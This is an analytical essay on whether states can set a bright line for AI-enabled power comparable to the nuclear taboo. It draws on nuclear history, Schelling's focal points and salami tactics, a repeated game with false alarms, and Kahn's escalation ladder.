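# Can AI power have a bright line like the one against nuclear use?

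## The nuclear line and what AI power lacks

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, even though nuclear-armed states have since lost wars and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear exchange over Cuba in 1962. Part of the explanation is that anyone can tell nuclear use from everything else a state might do. A nuclear explosion over an enemy's cities or forces is a single visible act, so a government that wants to avoid crossing the boundary knows what not to do. Such a boundary is called a bright line because it is so simple and visible that all sides can tell whether somebody has crossed it.

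AI power here means the ability AI gives a state to get its way through force, intrusion, economic pressure or influence over information. Unlike nuclear weapons, states can use it every day, often without admitting it. The question is whether they can learn to hold back as they have with nuclear weapons, and whether they can settle on points past which a rival should expect a much harsher response. A state may cross a rival's limit by mistake if it can't tell where that limit lies, and may tolerate a little more each year if it never sets a limit of its own.

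Norm, threshold, firebreak and red line mean different things. A norm is a shared belief about which conduct is right or wrong for a given kind of actor. A threshold is the point at which states expect a rival's conduct to bring a different and stronger kind of response. A firebreak is a wide, recognised gap between two levels of conflict, so that passing from one to the other takes a separate decision. A red line is an act that a state, company or campaign has declared unacceptable, whether or not others can tell when it occurs. A government can declare secret tampering with its elections a red line, but the line is not bright if nobody can detect the tampering.

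### What the taboo covers

In this debate, nuclear use means exploding a nuclear weapon against an enemy. Building warheads, testing them, loading them onto submarines or threatening to fire them does not count. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. On this definition, the taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, which is separate from the record of non-use but may help to explain it.

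The prohibition has odd gaps for a taboo. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and prepare to use them, until they disarm. In 1996 the World Court found nuclear use "generally" unlawful but could not decide whether that held for a state whose survival was at stake. US agencies also disagreed about what counted as a nuclear weapon. During the NPT negotiations, the arms control agency wanted the term to cover every nuclear explosion, while the Atomic Energy Commission wanted an exemption for industrial blasts. The United States ended its programme of "peaceful" explosions in 1974, partly because officials worried that it could make nuclear weapons more appealing.

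The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that "taboo" is the right word. He prefers "tradition of nonuse", a habit that leaders keep up because they fear retaliation and bad precedents. A prudent habit can lapse when a leader decides it is no longer useful, and one violation may be enough to end it, whereas a moral prohibition can outlast a violation. The record of nonuse cannot show which account is right, since both predict it. Tannenwald relies instead on what leaders said in private, where they talked about an obligation, often with irritation. Their remarks are good evidence that belief in an obligation existed but weaker evidence that the leaders shared it. A president who feels no revulsion himself would treat other people's revulsion as one more consequence to weigh, so in his case Sagan's account and Tannenwald's nearly agree.

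### Who drew the line

Destructiveness did not set the first atomic bombs apart from conventional bombing. By the estimates Tannenwald collects, the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, while the bomb on Hiroshima killed 70,000 to 80,000 at once and the one on Nagasaki 35,000 to 40,000. In a survey soon after the war, about 86 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, and the air force treated the new weapon as an addition to its existing strategy. By the end of the 1950s engineers could build nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs, so explosive power could not separate the two kinds of weapon either.

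The Eisenhower administration spent years trying to prevent a boundary from forming between nuclear and other weapons. In February 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between them. A planning paper that May stated that the atomic weapon "differs only in degree" from others, according to Tannenwald and Acton's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*. In October Dulles complained of a taboo and said the government had to find some way to remove it. That same month Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions. In March 1955, during a crisis with China over islands off its coast, Eisenhower was asked about using them. He answered that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would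 use a bullet or anything else."

The campaign failed. Dulles conceded in 1957 that world opinion would not accept nuclear weapons in local wars. A year later, Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed his policy of threatening massive nuclear retaliation. By September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson could state the opposite view as settled doctrine: "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." He noted that nuclear weapons had not been used for nineteen years and called any decision to use them again a political one "of the highest order". That took the decision away from officers judging what a given warhead could do to a given target.

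Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the line against nuclear use to people who had no bomb. The largest protests followed the hydrogen bomb tests of the mid-1950s, when radioactive strontium from testing was already turning up in milk. Scientists, churches and groups such as Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament recast the bomb as closer to poison gas than to a large explosive. Power politics also helped. A communist-led peace council started the Stockholm petition of 1950 to ban the bomb, which suited Soviet strategy, and some 500 million people signed it.

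States without nuclear weapons used the United Nations to oppose them. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for eliminating atomic weapons. In 1948 a UN commission adopted a definition of "weapons of mass destruction" that put atomic explosives in the same class as lethal chemical and biological weapons. From 1961 the nonaligned states repeatedly passed resolutions calling for a ban on use, and the nuclear powers had to keep defending their position. The United States accepted its first legal restriction on nuclear use in 1967, when it joined a nuclear-free zone that Mexico had proposed for Latin America.

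Two American choices also mattered. President Harry Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody and reserved the decision to use them for the president. The government also repeatedly held back from using them, in Korea and afterwards, which set a precedent whatever the reason for each decision. Tannenwald gives luck a large role, suggesting that the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. Her evidence is strongest for the United States, the government that fought the taboo hardest, and she is much less sure about Soviet beliefs.

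The economist Thomas Schelling had a simpler explanation. He saw "no nuclear weapons" as a focal point, an outcome that parties who cannot bargain openly converge on because it stands out to all of them. Tannenwald replies that nothing stands out by nature. People had to create the line, then defend it each time a new weapon threatened to blur it. In 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued against acquiring small or enhanced-radiation warheads merely to break down the distinction between nuclear and other war. Public protest led President Jimmy Carter to shelve one such weapon, the neutron bomb, in the late 1970s, although it was hardly more inhumane than the warheads already in the arsenal.

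### Why leaders have held back

Researchers usually explain nuclear non-use by fear or morality. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) argue that this division is too coarse and distinguish five mechanisms. Their test case is the new generation of accurate, low-yield warheads. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons of force, compared with 300 for a Minuteman missile's warhead, and may land within five metres of its target. By one calculation they cite, a strike on China's missile silos with Minutemen would kill three to four million people, while precision weapons might kill as few as 700.

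| Mechanism | What holds leaders back | Likely effect of small, accurate warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Fear of unacceptable damage in return | Use becomes more tempting, since both the strike and the reply may do less harm |
| Credibility | Belief that the rival really would answer with nuclear weapons | Use becomes less likely, since a limited threat is easier to believe |
| Taboo | Belief that nuclear weapons of any size are illegitimate | Little change |
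| Protection of noncombatants | The rule against targeting civilians or killing them out of proportion | The objection weakens as expected civilian deaths fall |
| Contested norms | The outcome of an argument between rival moral claims | Depends on who wins the argument |

Recent studies of non-use, many of them survey experiments, treat the cost and credibility of retaliation as a single fear, as Goddard and Larkin complain. Deterrence theorists have long argued over which matters more, and the two can conflict. A threat to destroy a country in reply to a minor attack carries an enormous cost but is hard to believe. Unlike the others, the last mechanism treats a norm as something people keep fighting over. *Five questions on the logic of nuclear nonuse*, from the University of California institute IGCC, gives the example that somebody could argue against the taboo by saying one small nuclear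 strike would kill fewer people than conventional fighting. Survey experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the taboo constrains ordinary citizens.

That argument is relevant again because nuclear restraint is under heavy strain in 2026. New START, the treaty capping American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February, leaving the two countries without legally binding limits (Woolf 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). The NPT's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. In late 2025 Washington and Moscow both threatened to resume nuclear testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In August the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, spoke of "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University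 of Pennsylvania, reads the phrase as a sign that governments are investing in deterrence over cooperation.

Recent crises have also come near the line. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) cites an American estimate from 2022 that put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. It also lists the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, the first large-scale air combat between nuclear-armed states. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in either case, and *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) still counts the taboo among the intact pillars of the nuclear order. These two near misses are weak evidence for that judgement, since luck could also explain why no nuclear weapon was used.

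### Four ways AI power differs

AI is a general-purpose technology. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares it to electricity, which other machines and organisations run on, and says militaries can use it to sift intelligence, advise commanders, guide weapons, and attack or defend computer networks. The power AI gives differs from a nuclear explosion in four ways.

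A nuclear strike is a single event, but a state gains AI power gradually. It builds or buys a model, then connects it to its intelligence files, then to its planning staff, and then perhaps to its drones. Lonergan sees this as a problem for deterring a rival from developing very powerful AI, because such deterrence assumes that the rival either has developed it or has not, and that outsiders could see when the rival passed the critical point.

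Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act with enough confidence to respond, is also harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. The source of a warhead that arrives on a missile is seldom in doubt. Even the engineers who built an AI model may be unable to reconstruct why it did something, and companies keep their training data and often the models themselves secret. A rival's order, a contractor's mistake and a malfunction can look much the same from outside. Lonergan concludes that states will struggle to define what would count as a deliberate violation.

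The effects of AI power also come in degrees. An intruder in a power company's network can copy a file, map the controls, leave a way back in, cut off the electricity, or do many things in between. Nuclear weapons come in degrees too, but a nuclear chain reaction either happens or it does not. Campaigners and diplomats could base a line on that physical fact, though it did not require them to draw one. Nobody has found an equivalent fact in software.

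Finally, AI power overlaps with ordinary commerce and spying. Private firms make most of the leading systems, and a model that helps a bank find flaws in its own software can help an intelligence service find them in someone else's. States have long spied on each other without treating it as war, and the access they gain by spying can often be used for sabotage too. Much of this conduct belongs to the gray zone, the hostile competition that states keep below the threshold of open war.

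*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works list similar obstacles, including that software is hard to detect. Hatz defends the comparison anyway, because it is useful to learn that a policy that worked for the bomb would fail for AI. Several of the works add that AI has had no Hiroshima to unite opinion about its dangers. But according to Tannenwald's history, Hiroshima did not unite opinion against the bomb, at least in the United States, where most people approved of the bombing. The revulsion came in the following decade, with fallout and organised protest, so AI norms may not depend on a similar shock.

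The four features weaken some of Goddard and Larkin's mechanisms more than others. Fear of retaliation requires a known culprit, and a credible threat requires a recognisable act. Protection of noncombatants applies directly to AI that picks bombing targets, but hardly at all to theft or propaganda. A taboo needs a clear category of forbidden things. Contested norms can start from a vague boundary, because part of the dispute is about where the boundary should go, so they are probably the most likely route for AI.

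A sceptic can answer that all these contrasts are matters of degree, because states use nuclear weapons continuously too. Some 2,000 American and Russian warheads stand on high alert, and each president would have four to eight minutes to decide on a launch, according to *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever* (Evans, 2026). Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats since 2022 to deter Western support for Ukraine. Bunn notes that during the 1961 Berlin crisis the American president asked for an option that would "visibly increase the risk of nuclear war." The sharp division between using force and not using it may itself be a Western way of thinking. Lonergan cites research by Dima Adamsky finding that Russia sees deterrence as a continuum across peace and war.

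The objection is right about how nuclear power works, and it changes what AI should be compared with. The taboo never covered alerts and threats, which nuclear states have managed through hotlines and treaties with mixed results. Most AI power resembles those alerts and threats, but it lacks the explosion that everyone would recognise and that gives nuclear threats their weight. Even Russia, whatever its theory of a continuum, has made nuclear threats for years without using a nuclear weapon.

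The nuclear line applies directly to AI in one case, where a machine might launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision. Perry World House observes that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitments to renounce it. The case is clear because it involves nuclear weapons.

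## Game theory: why simple lines hold and sliding scales give way

Governments at war, or close to it, can seldom negotiate the limits of their conflict. Each has to guess which limits the other will keep, knowing that the other is guessing too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called this tacit bargaining and argued that it favours simple limits over finely graded ones, even when the graded ones would be fairer or more sensible.

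### Focal points

Schelling gave an informal sample of about forty people a set of puzzles. In one, they had to meet somebody in New York City without agreeing on a place or time or being able to communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. When he showed people a map with one house and several crossroads, the eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who went to crossroads each picked a different one. A good meeting place therefore has to be unique as well as prominent.

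Focal points still work when interests conflict. In another puzzle, two commanders each wanted as much territory as possible but also wanted to avoid a fight. Without communicating, each drew the line that his troops would occupy, and the two sides clashed unless their lines matched. Most players drew theirs exactly along a river. The fifteen who ignored the river drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 ways to pair them as opponents would have avoided a clash. A commander on the worse side of the river loses out, but he can't expect his opponent to choose any other line.

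Extra detail can destroy a focal point. Schelling asked two people with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a $25 tax without talking, and most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split. The proportional rule was as fair as before, but people could no longer count on each other to pick it.

He thought the same pull operates when the parties can talk. Somebody who has demanded 60 percent and retreats to 50 can hold firm there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. The only argument for stopping at a particular place may be "If not here, where?"

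The puzzles are weak evidence about war, because the samples were small and the players risked nothing. Schelling admitted that two facts were more persuasive than all his reasoning: the Korean War stayed limited, and nobody used gas on the battlefields of the Second World War.

### "No nuclears" and "some nuclears"

Schelling applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage reprinted in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). He argued that "no nuclears" needs no explanation, while "some nuclears" starts an argument with no natural end. If ten weapons are allowed, why not eleven, or a hundred? If they may be used only on troops in the field, how close to a village? If only on the bridge over the Yalu River, why not on the next target, which is almost as tempting?

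In his earlier book, Schelling proposed a test. Several people separately write out a limit on nuclear use, choosing any combination of size, target, frequency and warning, and they win a prize only if all their answers match. He predicted that people who wrote "none at all" would match others, and that people who wrote something subtler would match few or none. Better engineering makes the subtler answers harder to match, because when weapons come in every size, no size is an obvious place to stop.

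Schelling did not always follow his own logic. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) describes a memo that Schelling wrote in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, and that President Kennedy read. It recommended planning for a limited use of nuclear weapons as a way to bargain, with targets chosen for the message they would send to Soviet leaders. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later raised an objection to it that matches Schelling's own point about "some nuclears". If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would answer with twelve, and sooner or later somebody would decide to strike first with everything.

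The same reasoning applies to gas. "Some gas" might mean gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and several of these rules might have been fairer than a complete ban. But armies could only guess at each other's rules, and the one obvious rule was no gas at all. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed chemical weapons in war. Schelling thought the treaty supplied a ready-made rule that each side could keep as long as the other did, but did not explain the restraint by itself.

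Nationality is another all-or-nothing limit. Schelling (2005) observed in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that a single company of American infantry would look like deeper involvement in a foreign war than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. Money and soldiers might be militarily interchangeable, but everyone can see whether a country has sent soldiers, and there is no obvious point at which ammunition becomes too much.

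During the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb airbases on the Chinese side of the Yalu, the river that forms the border between North Korea and China. The unspoken rule was that Chinese bombing raids had to come from North Korea, so Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. This had no military purpose, but it let both sides keep treating the river as the limit of the war. Crossing it even slightly would have left no obvious place to stop short of a war with China.

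Such limits depend on what each side expects of the other, so a government can weaken one by acting as though it did not exist. Schelling warned that an opponent of a limit may challenge it when it hardly matters, so that it is out of the way when it does. In 1954, Vietnamese forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed using atomic bombs there. Schelling cites the historian McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that part of the attraction was to make such bombs internationally acceptable.

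Schelling's test is just as useful for AI. "No AI in war" is as simple as "no gas", but militaries already use AI and would not give it up. Each government could interpret "no excessive use of AI" differently. Limits on targets are closer to a clear boundary like the river. Two hostile governments might separately arrive at "leave the other side's power grid alone", because a power grid, like a country, is either attacked or not. That rule is harder to apply to the quiet preparations that come before an attack.

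### Salami tactics

Salami tactics divide a forbidden act into steps too small to provoke a response. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, said children invented them. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. Then he wades about, and before long his parents are telling him not to swim out of sight.

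*Salami Tactics* (2021) defines the term more strictly as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at a rival's expense without provoking major retaliation. In a fait accompli, a state changes the situation first and leaves its rival to decide whether to reverse it. The article cites one count in which states since the First World War have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by threats.

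Suppose that a victim loses 3 from each step and would lose 10 by responding. A victim that looks at one step at a time never responds, because it would lose 10 to prevent a loss of 3. After five steps it has lost 15, more than it would have lost by responding.

Now suppose the victim knows that five steps are planned, and that a response would undo the latest step and prevent the rest but not recover earlier losses.

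| Step just taken | Already lost for good | What a response would save | Worth spending 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | No |
| 5 | 12 | 3 | No |

A victim that expects the whole series of steps should therefore respond to the first. If it waits until the third to be certain of the pattern, responding is no longer worthwhile, and it is rational to give up the rest.

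In practice the victim has to guess whether more steps will follow. Suppose it thinks a five-step campaign has probability c and otherwise expects the first step to be the last. Responding at once saves 3 for certain and another 12 with probability c, which justifies a loss of 10 when c is above 7/12, or about 58 percent. If the response cannot undo the first step, c has to be above about 83 percent. Stolen files are a loss of this kind, because nobody can make the thief forget their contents, so theft should be harder to deter than the seizure of something the victim can take back.

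In *Salami Tactics*, the rival gives way when it expects to lose more by retaliating than it would save in present and future influence. The aggressor therefore gains by presenting each move as limited and justified, or as the work of private citizens. The paper applies this to the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s and to Russia's moves into Georgia and Ukraine. Operations run through software suit this tactic because they are easy to repeat and to blame on somebody else.

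Allies have to make the same guess. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker who strikes one target while others look on. If the others think the attack is a private quarrel, they stay out and the isolated victim surrenders. The attacker can divide them more easily when attacks are expensive and when one victim's fate has little bearing on another's. This suggests a modest benefit if AI makes attacks cheaper, because each attack may then look more like part of a campaign and bystanders would have more reason to help.

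### When it pays to wait

Punishing the first step is not always right. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) analyses a small attack that a larger one may follow. Some attackers will make the small attack whatever the threatened punishment, so punishing them at once achieves little. Some of them will then stop. A defender who waits learns whether the attacker will stop and can save its punishment for the larger attack. Their example is Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974, met almost no response and never went on to attack the Greek part of the island or Greece itself.

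They find an exception when a strong defender can punish with little loss and a weak one cannot. The strong defender may then do best to strike back early to show its strength, since a defender who doesn't reveals weakness and suffers the larger attack. Treisman (2004) gives another reason for patience, that fighting uses up the resources needed to fight again. A country with only 10 units of resources can answer one campaign but is then exposed to the next.

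Levine and Ohanian's model leads to a different conclusion from the salami example because it assumes the next attack will be bigger, which gives a patient defender a clear occasion to act. A salami slicer avoids any step large enough to create that occasion. Most AI power is more like a series of small, steady intrusions than a probe followed by an invasion, so the case for responding early looks stronger here, at least where doing so would not harm the defender too much.

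Schelling's remedy was to respond in small steps too. Where harm builds up by degrees, he thought it unwise to name one critical amount as intolerable, because a threat to do nothing below that amount and everything above it is hard to believe. A donor who threatens to end all aid over corruption may not be taken seriously, while one who trims the budget a little after each misuse probably will be. In the example, the victim should answer every step if it can find replies that cost 2 and undo one step each. He also suggested an occasional unreasonable reaction. If a step gains the aggressor 3 and a full response would cost it 20, a victim who responds to one step in six, at random, makes the aggressor lose on average by slicing. The victim must then be willing to accept a cost of 10 over a loss of 3, which is hard to promise without a reputation for doing it.

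All of these remedies work only if the victim notices the steps. *Salami slicing* is also a term for fraud, such as rounding down thousands of payments and keeping the fractions of a penny. *How to detect a salami slicer* (2020) models an account whose balance moves up and down at random while a thief may be draining it. The owner sees only the total, and the thief has to weigh stealing faster against a higher risk of being noticed. A government watching its own networks is in much the same position as the owner.

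### A repeated game with unreliable alarms

Noise matters because most restraint between rivals depends on what they expect to gain from future dealings. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that many agreements hold only because cheating now would destroy opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. He also noted that the parties often can't observe compliance, so they have to tie the bargain to something they can observe, even when it is a poor guide to what anyone did. For example, someone who bribes a voter in a secret ballot can't see the vote, so he can only make payment depend on winning the election.

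A small game combines the two points. Two rivals play repeated rounds, and in each round each rival chooses whether to hold back or violate the limit between them. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival holds back | Rival violates |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 each | You get 0, rival gets 5 |
| You violate | You get 5, rival gets 0 | 1 each |

Neither side sees directly what the other did, but after each round an alarm may sound that both can hear. The alarm sounds with probability q if both held back, which is a false alarm, and with probability p if one of them violated. After the first alarm, both sides violate in every round and earn 1 each time. Neither has a reason to return to restraint alone, because it would then get 0.

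Let d be the weight each side puts on payoffs in the next round. At d = 1 they count as much as payoffs today, and at d = 0 they count for nothing. Impatience lowers d, and so does any chance that the rivalry or the government will not last until the next round.

Call the total value of the future after a collapse W. It consists of 1 now plus the same future again, discounted:

W = 1 + dW

Call the total value while restraint lasts V. Each side gets 3 now. Next round restraint is still in place with probability 1 − q and has collapsed with probability q:

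V = 3 + d(1 − q)V + dqW

A side that violates once, and then returns to holding back, gets 5 now but runs the higher risk p:

5 + d(1 − p)V + dpW

Holding back is at least as good when V is no smaller than this last sum. Cancelling the common terms leaves

d(p − q)(V − W) ≥ 2

The right-hand side is the temptation, 5 − 3. The left-hand side is the extra chance of collapse that a violation brings, multiplied by what a collapse destroys. To find V − W, subtract the first equation from the second, which gives V − W = 2 + d(1 − q)(V − W), and therefore

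V − W = 2 / (1 − d(1 − q))

Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives the result:

d ≥ 1 / (1 + p − 2q)

If one violation does not pay, a string of them does not pay either, so this condition is all that restraint needs.

| Chance of alarm after a violation (p) | Chance of a false alarm (q) | Weight on the future needed (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
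| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.11, so restraint is impossible |

The top row is close to the nuclear case, where explosions are always detected and there are no false alarms. Rivals there can be quite short-sighted and still hold back. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, they must value the next round at 91 percent of the present one. A leader who sees a one-in-five chance of losing office before the next round will value it at 80 percent at most, and so will violate the limit. In the bottom row, even perfectly patient rivals can't sustain restraint, although the limit itself may be just as clearly defined.

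False alarms enter the formula twice, which is why q appears with a 2. They narrow the difference between what happens to violators and to everyone else. They also make restraint less valuable, because it is likely to break down soon whatever anyone does. At q = 0.1, restraint lasts ten rounds on average even if nobody cheats.

### Forgiveness and its limits

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out a gentler rule than ending restraint forever after one alarm. Their rule is for cartels whose members can't see each other's output and observe only a fluctuating market price. When the price falls too far, the firms fight a price war for a fixed period and then go back to cooperating. Price wars break out from time to time even though nobody has cheated, because firms would cheat if low prices went unpunished.

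With the same approach, false alarms do much less damage in the rivals' game. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 again, and d = 0.95, a breakdown must last at least fifteen rounds to deter violations. With a fifteen-round breakdown, each side averages about 1.99 a round, counting later rounds for less, compared with 1.69 when the first alarm causes a permanent breakdown. The required weight on the future does not fall below 0.91, because a shorter punishment deters less.

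More forgiving punishments don't make restraint worthwhile in the bottom row. To deter a violation, an alarm has to reduce each side's payoff by at least 2/(p − q), valued one round ahead, where p is the chance that a violation sets off an alarm and q is the chance of a false alarm. False alarms therefore reduce the payoff by at least 2q/(p − q) per round on average. Restraint yields only 2 more per round than collapse (3 against 1), so false alarms cancel the whole benefit unless p is more than twice q, however the rivals arrange the punishment.

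That proof assumes that an alarm leads to the same treatment for both sides. If the alarm also identified the culprit, the culprit could make amends by holding back for a few rounds while the other side violated. The pair would then earn a combined 5 a round instead of 2. Attribution would therefore make mistakes far less wasteful, as well as helping with deterrence.

A government can decide how much evidence it needs before raising an alarm. Suppose its analysts catch 30 percent of violations and raise false alarms 10 percent of the time. If they insist on better evidence, they might catch only 20 percent but raise false alarms just 2 percent of the time. The required weight on the future then falls from 0.91 to 0.86, so being more cautious about accusing a rival makes restraint easier, even though more violations go unnoticed. Rivals can also lower the false-alarm rate, q, by explaining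 odd incidents to each other, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to do in their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.

A sharp line helps in this game by changing p and q. When everybody knows what counts as a violation, people are less likely to mistake innocent conduct for one. But a ban on planting malicious code in a rival's power grid could be clear and still fail, because p is so low. A ban on using AI to "interfere" in a rival's politics has a high q instead, because people might mistake any lively foreign argument online for interference.

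In the game, both sides hear the same alarm, but in real life they may not. When a country finds an intruder in its networks, the government it suspects may be innocent and may not know about the intrusion. That government would then see retaliation as an unprovoked violation and feel bound to respond.

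## Escalation ladders and where AI-enabled coercion fits on them

Schelling wrote about single lines that rivals either keep or cross. Governments also have to judge how hostile acts compare with one another, so that they can respond without overreacting. They usually do this with an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts from mild to extreme. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known one in *On Escalation* in 1965.

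### Kahn's 44 rungs

Kahn arranged 44 rungs in seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next. *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a page on the gaming site Baloogan Campaign Wiki, reproduces his description of each rung.

| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | What changes on entering it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | | Solemn declarations |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Somebody "rocks the boat" | A show of force |
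| 10–20 | Intense crises | People start to believe nuclear war could happen | A large conventional war |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | "No nuclear use" ends | A local nuclear strike as a warning |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | The enemy's homeland is no longer safe | A strike on a bridge or dam |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | General war begins | An attack on missile forces |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Cities become targets | "Spasm" war, with everything fired at once |

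Kahn's ladder includes nuclear explosions below the "no nuclear use" threshold. At rung 15, "barely nuclear war", a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, or a government uses one and tries to make it look like an accident. Kahn presumed that the other side would treat this as an accident or a limited episode. Only an unmistakably deliberate use crossed the threshold, so even the nuclear line depended partly on what people believed about intent.

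Kahn acknowledged that other recognisable limits existed, but still wrote that none was "so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion" or so easily understood as the nuclear threshold. The Hudson Institute includes the passage in a collection of his remarks. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official, had called the nuclear threshold a firebreak that both sides could recognise. Kahn expected two or three nuclear uses to wear it down, and thought runaway escalation more likely after the second or third use than after the first. Because governments can seldom restore a broken convention, he advised them to protect whatever thresholds they had.

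He did not think a crisis had to move up the ladder in order. He called the ladder a list of options, with many paths between a minor crisis and all-out war, none of them inevitable. Prospect traces this view to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step.

### What users of a ladder take for granted

A planner who picks a reply from an escalation ladder assumes that the rival ranks acts in the same order. That was doubtful even in 1965, when Kahn put a provocative break in diplomatic relations at rung 10, as a sign that war might be near, but admitted that people would sometimes see it as a frivolous gesture. In *What Kahn Got Wrong*, a personal essay, Tow (2026) argues that the model's main fault is Kahn's assumption that rivals were similar enough to interpret each other's signals the same way.

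The planner also assumes that the rival can see each step. Mobilisations and ultimatums are meant to be seen. Kahn gave secret harassment a single rung, the eighth, which covers more or less illegal acts carried out "through clandestine or unattributed channels". Much of what states now do in the gray zone would have to go on that rung.

Both sides must also know which rung they are on, and they can lose track. Kahn's rung 11 puts forces on super-ready status, yet American strategic forces were already on partial alert in peacetime. He noted that this had built up gradually and drew hardly any criticism, though it would have drawn heavy criticism ten years earlier. A government can also climb the ladder without any single act looking extreme. In compound escalation, Kahn's rung 13, it retaliates in a different part of the world from the main conflict, which raises the overall level of escalation.

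AI may make it easier for a crisis to skip rungs on the escalation ladder. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warn that AI-enabled gray-zone activity could turn a minor crisis into a major war without passing through the stages between, though they give no example. Their other claim, which is easier to check, is that nobody knows how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, because states have not made their red lines clear.

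### Three acts, four rankings

Here are three hypothetical acts by one state against another. In the first, AI agents break into a power company's control network, map it and leave themselves a way back in, but switch nothing off. In the second, a government orders its companies to stop selling AI chips to the rival and to cut off its access to their models. In the third, thousands of automated accounts pose as local voters and argue with real ones for the six weeks before an election.

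None of them has a firm place on Kahn's ladder. The cut-off could be an unfriendly economic gesture at rung 2, "legal" harassment at rung 7 or, if every supplier in the world joined in, something like the worldwide embargo at rung 20. The intrusion belongs at rung 8 if it stays secret. If the victim finds it and decides that the attacker meant it to be found, it looks more like the menacing display without obvious damage at rung 18. The influence campaign also fits rung 8, which includes acts meant to confuse and discredit an opponent, though Kahn called that rung "harassing acts of violence" and the campaign uses only words.

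Ranking the acts against each other is no easier, because the answer depends on what the planner measures.

| Measure | Mildest | Middle | Most serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Cut-off | Influence campaign | Grid intrusion |
| Effect so far | Grid intrusion | Influence campaign | Cut-off |
| Target | Cut-off | Grid intrusion | Influence campaign |
| Confidence in authorship | Influence campaign | Grid intrusion | Cut-off |

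Ranked by means, the cut-off is the mildest of the three, because a state is using its legal power over its own companies. The campaign is more serious because it depends on false identities, and the intrusion is the most serious because it is a break-in. Ranked by effect, the order reverses. The intruders have damaged nothing, the campaign may have changed some votes, and the cut-off holds up work in laboratories and companies across the target country.

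Ranking by target puts the election first because it decides who governs, then the grid, which keeps hospitals running, and then the companies that buy chips. Ranking by how easily each act can be traced to its author also reverses this order. A government publishes its order cutting off chips, so everyone knows who did it, and the victim's public will expect a response. Intruders in the grid leave code that investigators can study, although the intruders may have copied another country's methods. With the influence campaign, investigators have to separate the fake voters from sincere ones before they can ask who is behind the fake ones.

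Adding up the places does not rank the acts. With one point for mildest and three for most serious, each act scores eight, and in any pair, each act ranks higher on two of the four measures. Officials could order the acts differently without either being mistaken. One who cares more about hospitals than about a clean election would swap the top two places under target, which puts the intrusion narrowly ahead. Another might give most weight to effect and put the cut-off first.

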